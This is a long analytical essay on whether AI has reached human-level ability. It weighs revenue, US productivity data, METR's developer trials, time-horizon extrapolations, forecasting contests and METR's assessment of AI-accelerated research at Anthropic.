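Two months is also too short to judge a new model by its sales. Businesses set budgets and sign contracts months ahead, so most of OpenAI's November revenue probably came from decisions customers made before they could try GPT-6.2. A single total can hide different trends. OpenAI told Forlini that its revenue rate from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing rapidly. Advertising revenue depends on how many people use ChatGPT and what advertisers will pay to reach them, so it can grow without any improvement in the model.

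No revenue figure clearly corresponds to human-level intelligence. One possible benchmark is the total wages people earn for the same work. Workers in the 44 occupations covered by GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, and OpenAI's revenue of $50 billion is 1.7% of that. But a model that did all of this work for a tenth of the wages would bring in only $300 billion, and strong competition could push that figure much lower. AI could therefore replace nearly all of these workers while AI companies' revenue remained a small fraction of what those workers had earned.

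### US productivity growth

Labor productivity is output divided by hours worked. It avoids some problems of revenue figures because it includes gains that AI companies pass on to business customers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the first official estimate of US productivity growth from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. On December 8, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised that estimate to 2.4%.

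Measures of AI capability changed much more over about the same period:

| Measure | Change in roughly a year |
|---|---|
| US output per hour worked | up 2.4% |
| ECI, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | up 19 points |
| Length of the tasks models can complete | about 10 times as long |
| Remote Labor Index, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | from 1.7% to 15.8% of projects |

The first row shows that the gains in the other rows had not yet led to unusual growth in the economy as a whole. It doesn't show that those gains were small, because the rows have no common unit. US productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947 and by 2.3% a year since late 2019, well before ChatGPT appeared. The recent rate is an acceleration compared with 2007 to 2019, when productivity grew by 1.5% a year, but not compared with the longer average.

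Productivity figures can test claims about large effects. In a note on definitions, METR (2026) discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Anthropic's Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of the tasks in the economy, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, making them five times as fast. The formula is

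gain ≈ share of tasks × ln(speed-up) = 0.11 × ln 5

A 17% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth. With the 1.5% rate of 2007 to 2019 as the base, growth would be about 3.1%. One year of 2.4% growth can't rule this out, but several such years would be strong evidence against it.

METR suspects that the estimate is too high because people choose which tasks to give Claude. A translator may give Claude paragraphs that it translates five times as fast as they could, but the rest of their work may include legal documents that Claude speeds up much less.

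National productivity figures are too noisy to show small effects. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate for that quarter, as a yearly rate. A month later the bureau raised it to 4.9% and raised its estimate for the whole year by 0.3 points. If an industry that produced 2% of US output became 10% more productive in a year, national productivity would rise by only 0.2 points, less than the revision to the whole-year estimate. AI could therefore change such an industry considerably without a visible effect on national productivity.

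For the same reason, the 4.9% is weak evidence that AI has begun to transform the economy. It was the highest quarterly rate since the third quarter of 2020, when the pandemic distorted both output and hours. To attribute growth to AI, economists would also need to know how fast productivity would have grown without it.

Output in the US nonfarm business sector has grown by 2.7% a year since late 2019, about half the 5% that Nadella set as his test for developed countries. By that standard, the AI revolution had not arrived by the autumn of 2026.

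### METR's trials of software developers

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes in an economy. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at METR with 16 programmers, who were paid $150 an hour. The programmers worked on large, public software projects and had an average of five years' experience on them.

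The developers listed real jobs that their projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each job whether they could use AI. If they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their working time, and METR compared the two groups:

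change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Defining the jobs before the coin flip was important. Other studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without more work getting done if developers write longer code or split the same work into smaller pieces.

Across 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, AI made the developers slower:

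| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. If people can misjudge the effect this badly after months of use, buyers' willingness to pay is a less reliable test of a tool than those who use revenue as a proxy for intelligence assume.

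The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. Several of these are specific to the setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very high standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The result doesn't apply to all programming, and Becker and colleagues expected that later models might speed up even this kind of work.

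METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 jobs. The results were better for AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

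Both later intervals include zero, and METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR thinks lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged people too. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

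The gain also varied between jobs and perhaps between people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on jobs where developers had predicted a large benefit, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Even that gain is modest, though these estimates don't cover the jobs and developers missing from the trial.

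For the ten developers in both trials, AI's effect on task time changed from +19% to −18%, making it about 1.45 times as helpful (1.19/0.82). METR's time horizon grew about fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither ratio is precise, but a large gain in the length of tasks that models can complete seems to have produced a much smaller gain in how fast people worked with them.

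People report larger effects than the trials have measured. In METR's survey in early 2026, the median worker said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. The median estimate of the value multiplier a year earlier was 1.3, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, so both could be right. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR staff, who know about the gap between perceived and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group.

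The difference between speed and value also explains why large reported speed-ups can have little effect on output. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. If AI halves the time for a code change, the engineer produces four documents and eight code changes a day.

- The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
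- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it is 41%.

If code changes had originally taken five hours each and AI made them five times as fast, the three gains would be 67%, 200% and 124%. The more a task speeds up, the more its benefit can be overstated. People start doing things that weren't worth the time before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small data set. Without AI, the dashboard would have taken them days, but they wouldn't have built it.

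METR avoided some of these problems by randomly assigning people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. People using Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study is one of the few direct measurements of how a change of model affects people's work, but it covers only one task, speeding up a training program, and it can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

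### High output without intelligence, and intelligence without output

A narrow tool can be worth a great deal. Suppose a program that can only fill in forms saves each of 100 million office workers ten minutes a day. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $500 million a day, or $125 billion over 250 working days, which is two and a half times OpenAI's annualized revenue. The shipping container, which has no intelligence, greatly increased world trade.

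A very capable model can also earn nothing if the company keeps it for internal use. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came from such a model. Even proofs that solve famous problems bring in little money, because few people pay for theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, was a major advance in AI capability, but it can hardly have affected output per hour.

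Revenue and productivity depend on how many people need a task done, what the alternatives cost and how often the task comes up. None of these is a property of the model. A small improvement that makes a model reliable enough for customer service could therefore be worth more than a large improvement in mathematics.

### Whether a long gap is evidence of missing abilities

Defenders of economic measures have a good reply to the objection about delay. A company doesn't have to reorganize around a capable new employee, who learns how the company works, asks colleagues for what is missing and fits into the existing process. If a model needs years of new software and redesigned workflows to become useful, it must lack some of the abilities that let a person adapt. On this view, the delay is evidence of those missing abilities, and economic measures should reflect it.

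The history of older technologies supports the reply more than it first seems to. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors because people had to redesign the factories first. A machine with human abilities could do much of that redesign itself.

There is also direct evidence that the models lack some abilities. Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Slow adoption can't explain this result, because Epoch AI was already trying to use the models. It also can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because the models received the projects and failed at most of them.

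Some delays in adoption would affect even a perfect model. A company may need legal approval before it shares customers' records with a model, and some decisions require a person who can take responsibility. A human expert without the right license would face similar obstacles. Long contracts and managers' distrust can also delay the adoption of a model that can fully do the work.

Adoption is probably easiest inside AI companies, where staff understand the models and can use them before release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for an effect there. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. This suggests that models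 can have large effects well before those effects appear in national statistics.

The finding is uncertain. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. AI research also has many tasks with clear answers, which suit current models better than most office work does.

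The longer productivity stays normal after a model's release, the stronger the evidence against the model's ability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model can do nearly any office job. If it can, they expect a 90% chance that productivity would still look normal after a year, because adoption takes time. If it can't, they put the chance at 99%. Normal productivity after one year should therefore lower their estimate only from 50% to about 48%. After ten years, the two chances might be 10% and 90%, and normal productivity should lower the estimate from 50% to 10%.

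By this reasoning, productivity growth in 2026 is good evidence about GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. If GPT-4 had been able to do most office work, more than three years should have been enough for some visible acceleration. The same figures are very weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than a month when the third quarter ended. Developers now replace their models within months, while companies can take years to adapt to them. The effects of several generations therefore overlap in the statistics, so they can't be used to measure how much better each model was than the last.

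## Projecting from past gains to human level

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known projection from past model generations to human level. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), the first essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he compared GPT-2 with a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, with a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of the same size by 2027 could produce AGI that works at the level of human experts, and called this "strikingly plausible".

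Aschenbrenner measured the jumps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute". *Situational Awareness Summarized* explains that this unit converts every kind of improvement into an equivalent amount of computing power. A training method that gives the same result with a tenth of the computing counts as one order of magnitude, the same as using ten times as many chips. In the abstract of a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024), he put the growth at about 0.5 orders a year from computing and 0.5 from better algorithms. That makes four orders over four years, a 10,000-fold increase. He allowed a range of three to six, plus gains from "unhobbling", or removing the limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has.

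### How the premises have held up

Growth in computing seems to have roughly matched his assumption, though developers no longer publish the figures. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and a speculative figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, from 2026, is 10²⁷. That would be an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude in about three years, or slightly more than 0.5 a year.

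The premise about algorithms was less accurate for a while. If effective compute in pretraining had grown tenfold every year, models should have steadily improved at predicting text. But the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely fell between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, before falling quickly in 2026.

Unhobbling turned out to matter more than the other gains Aschenbrenner counted. He expected it to give models tools, long-term memory and more time to think before answering. Tools and longer thinking arrived within months and produced much of the progress that followed. Memory still mostly consists of giving the model its old notes to read. Unhobbling is also the hardest part to express in orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how much extra compute would match the gain from a tool such as a web browser.

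A more basic problem with the comparison to schoolchildren is that school ages rank models without measuring the gaps between them, so "another jump of the same size" has no definite meaning until someone picks a measure. In terms of time horizon, that jump has already happened. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon rose from about two seconds to about four minutes, roughly seven doublings in four years. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose to about a working week, roughly nine doublings in three and a half years.

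Aschenbrenner was therefore right about the pace of progress, at least on software tasks. But in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 still failed at more than four in five freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. A jump of the size he predicted has not yet produced a system that can do most jobs, because the size of a jump doesn't determine what level of ability it reaches.

### How to make a projection that can fail

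A better projection has four steps:

1. Choose a measure with a human mark, meaning a score that a stated group of people achieved under the same conditions.
2. Fit several kinds of curve to the past results.
3. Hold back the most recent models, fit each curve to the older ones, and check how well it predicts the ones held back.
4. Report the range of dates from all the curves that did well, and widen it for errors in the latest score and in the human mark.

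Several curves are necessary because the same data can support very different dates for reaching human level. If a measure stood at 0, 2 and 5 in three successive years, a straight line would fit the points fairly well. A quadratic, which speeds up steadily, would fit them exactly, and so would a hyperbola that reaches infinity four years after the last point.

| Curve | Years until the measure reaches 12 | Years until it reaches 20 |
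|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Quadratic | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hyperbola | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The longest estimate is about twice the shortest when the mark is at 12, and about three times the shortest when it is at 20. Testing the curves on held-back recent models only partly narrows the choice between them. Epoch AI tested eight curves this way in its study of the 2024 acceleration. On each of the three measures that had sped up, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Testing predictions six months ahead is also weak evidence of which curve will hold for five years.

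### Testing six forecasting methods on the past

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods by backtesting, which means making forecasts from old data and checking them against later results. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earliest group and used it to predict the next. They then added that next group to the data and repeated the process.

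Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly, from either the model's release date or the computing used to train it. The other four took two steps:

general score = c × (date or logarithm of computing) + d

benchmark score = logistic(e × general score + f)

The general score was either a combination of results on other benchmarks or an Elo rating from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points:

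| Route to the benchmark score | From computing | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through combined benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

In both two-step versions, forecasts based on release date had smaller errors than those based on computing power, probably because the date also reflects improvements in algorithms. These error estimates are rough, since each test covered only a few leading models and some forecasts were for just two months ahead.

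Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026 from models' release dates and Elo ratings, which are public even for closed models. For SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, they forecast 87% with the best available setup and 54% with a simple one. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9%, among the best results at the time. The 87% forecast was about six points too high, well within the method's usual error. They had worried that it would be too low, because their data came mostly from before reasoning models.

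Even when a test has a human score to compare against, the date when models will match it can be uncertain. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, they expected models to match the experts' score around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

Other forecasters have predicted both too much progress and too little. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a rapid takeoff in AI, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. The best score that month was about 75%, as Aaron Staley pointed out in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted too little progress. In January 2026 she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she had raised that to more than 100. A 40-hour horizon in September that doubled by December would reach about 80 hours, much closer to her second forecast.

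### From a 12-hour task to a month of work

Suppose the goal is a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The number of doublings still needed is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

If each doubling takes seven months, the long-run average since 2019, the goal is 27 months away, in spring 2028. If each takes 3.5 months, it is 13 months away, in March 2027. The table repeats the calculation with other starting points:

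| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, central estimate (12 hours) | 3.8 | 27 months | 13 months |
| Opus 4.6, low end of the interval (5.3 hours) | 5.0 | 35 months | 17 months |
| Opus 4.6, high end of the interval (66 hours) | 1.3 | 9 months | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours) | 2.1 | 14 months | 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra at 80% success (about 8 hours) | 4.4 | 31 months | 15 months |

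The Astra rows start in September 2026 and use the working week that Faisal reports. They put the 50% goal between April and November 2027. The newer data moved the fast date back by a month and the slow date forward by about half a year. The horizon at 80% success is estimated as a fifth of the horizon at 50%, as in METR's earlier models. Requiring 80% success delays the goal by 8 to 17 months, more than the choice between the two models does.

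A month is also only a convenient goal. Cotra doubts that time horizons stay meaningful at such lengths, because people usually split a month-long project into parts. Hardly any job is a single year-long task in the way that fixing one bug is a one-hour task. If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continual progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

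Projections from tidy test tasks may also start from too long a horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own staff's work. An extrapolation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from internal work. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Reaching a working month from 12 minutes would take 9.7 doublings, which is 34 months at the fast pace and 68 at the slow one. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

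METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Astra's working week implies only about 8 hours at 80% success, which is still 40 times OpenAI's internal figure. Some of the gap could come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But the internal data deserve more weight than the test tasks in predicting when a model could take over a researcher's job.

### Why an index without a human mark gives no date

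The ECI has a clearer trend than most measures, but it doesn't include a human score. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, and the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year. At that rate, they would reach human level in five months if it were 180, 22 months if it were 200, and more than five years if it were 250. The index doesn't show which of these numbers is more likely to be right, and measuring the trend more precisely wouldn't change that.

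### Forecasting, where people supply the mark

The forecasting site Metaculus has people and AI systems predict the same future events, so neither side can look up the answers. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a round in which 173 bots answered 297 questions about events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared them with the ten best bots.

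For a yes-or-no question, the gap in points is

gap = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A gap of 20 points means that if the bots gave the true outcome 60%, the professionals gave it 73%. In spring 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question. A year later the gap had almost vanished, and Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) puts it at 0.26 points for questions from May to August. At that gap, the professionals would give 60.2% where the bots gave 60%. Wilson calls the result a statistical tie.

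A projection to human level needs one scale, a named group of people and the same questions for both sides, and this comparison has all three. Even so, extending the trend would have failed just past human level. The gap had been falling by 20 points a year, which would have put the bots six or seven points ahead by the summer, but it hardly changed after the spring. Chance could explain that, and so could a limit on how well anyone can predict partly random events.

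In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from comparing models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. But Dominus notes in *The Copier Line* (2026) that on some questions the forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none of the 527 had beaten the price. A program that copied the price would do about as well as the best people, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence of skill.

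### How AI-assisted research could bend the trend

All these projections assume that people will keep improving models at roughly the past rate. If models do a growing share of the research, each generation could help build the next one sooner.

In November 2026, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* calculated how much faster algorithms must improve to speed up overall AI progress by a given amount. Capability depends on computing and algorithms, and AI research mainly speeds up the algorithms. By Aschenbrenner's figures, each contributes 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. To double the total from 1 to 2 orders of magnitude a year while computing's contribution stays the same, algorithms must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before.

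Researchers also need computing for experiments, so their own work has to speed up by even more. Cotra assumes that

pace of discovery = √(research labor × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments follows its past trend, tripling the pace of research takes nine times the labor. Cotra allows a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

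The agreement between those numbers is less convincing than it looks. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so self-reports are poor evidence. The result also depends heavily on the formula's exponent. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, which gives labor more weight, tripling the pace would take about five times the labor. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take 39 times. In a July note from METR (2026), a researcher guessed that research and development as a whole would go twice as fast once researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast, close to the four times that Cotra's formula gives.

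Whether the trend accelerates depends on whether better tools speed up AI research more than harder problems slow it down. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon now takes 3.5 months. If AI's help made every doubling 10% shorter than the last, ten doublings would take 23 months instead of 35, and an unlimited number would fit into 35 months. If harder problems made each doubling 10% longer than the last, ten would take 56 months. The two cases differ by less than a month over the two doublings between Astra's time horizon and a month of work.

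### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of such an effect comes from METR's study inside Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

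The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3, because the interval leaves out some errors.

METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes all developers' models. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Yet AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In an earlier evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, METR (2026) found a substantial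 step up on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Much of the strongest evidence is missing from the public report. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the information could speed up its competitors. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

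Bottlenecks matter more to a projection than the pace so far. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't examine that finding. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could also explain the gains if only the public models are considered. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

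Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the earlier rate of progress. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. An amended securities filing of November 10 says that the company has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed from current ones. Few forecasters expected this so soon. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked about a threefold acceleration in effective compute by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. A doubling at one company is less than the forecast asked about, but with more than two years left, it suggests that 8% was too low.

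### Reasons the trend could slow

The computing used for training can't grow at the recent rate for long. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and its computing grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the run six years later needs a thousand times as much. Even if chips became ten times cheaper per calculation, that run would cost $100 billion. Growing revenue could pay for some of this. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue was flat that autumn, which shows how quickly such a trend can weaken.

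Data may also run short. Aschenbrenner himself considered the supply of training text a main uncertainty and thought getting around it would take new algorithms. OpenAI's loss stayed flat until late 2025, which fits that worry, but it fell in 2026, which suggests the company found a way to resume progress, at least for code.

Growth in reinforcement learning could also slow simply because developers started from almost nothing. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Raising the 1 to 10 adds only 9% to the total. Raising it again to 100 adds 82%, and the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole computing budget. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the 3.5-month doubling time is temporary,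 models can saturate the benchmarks without reaching AGI, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, success in choosing a new research direction is hard to define and slow to confirm. This could limit how much AI speeds up AI research. If people still had to do a tenth of a researcher's work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, AI could make researchers at most ten times as fast, which is about the speed-up Cotra thinks Anthropic already has.
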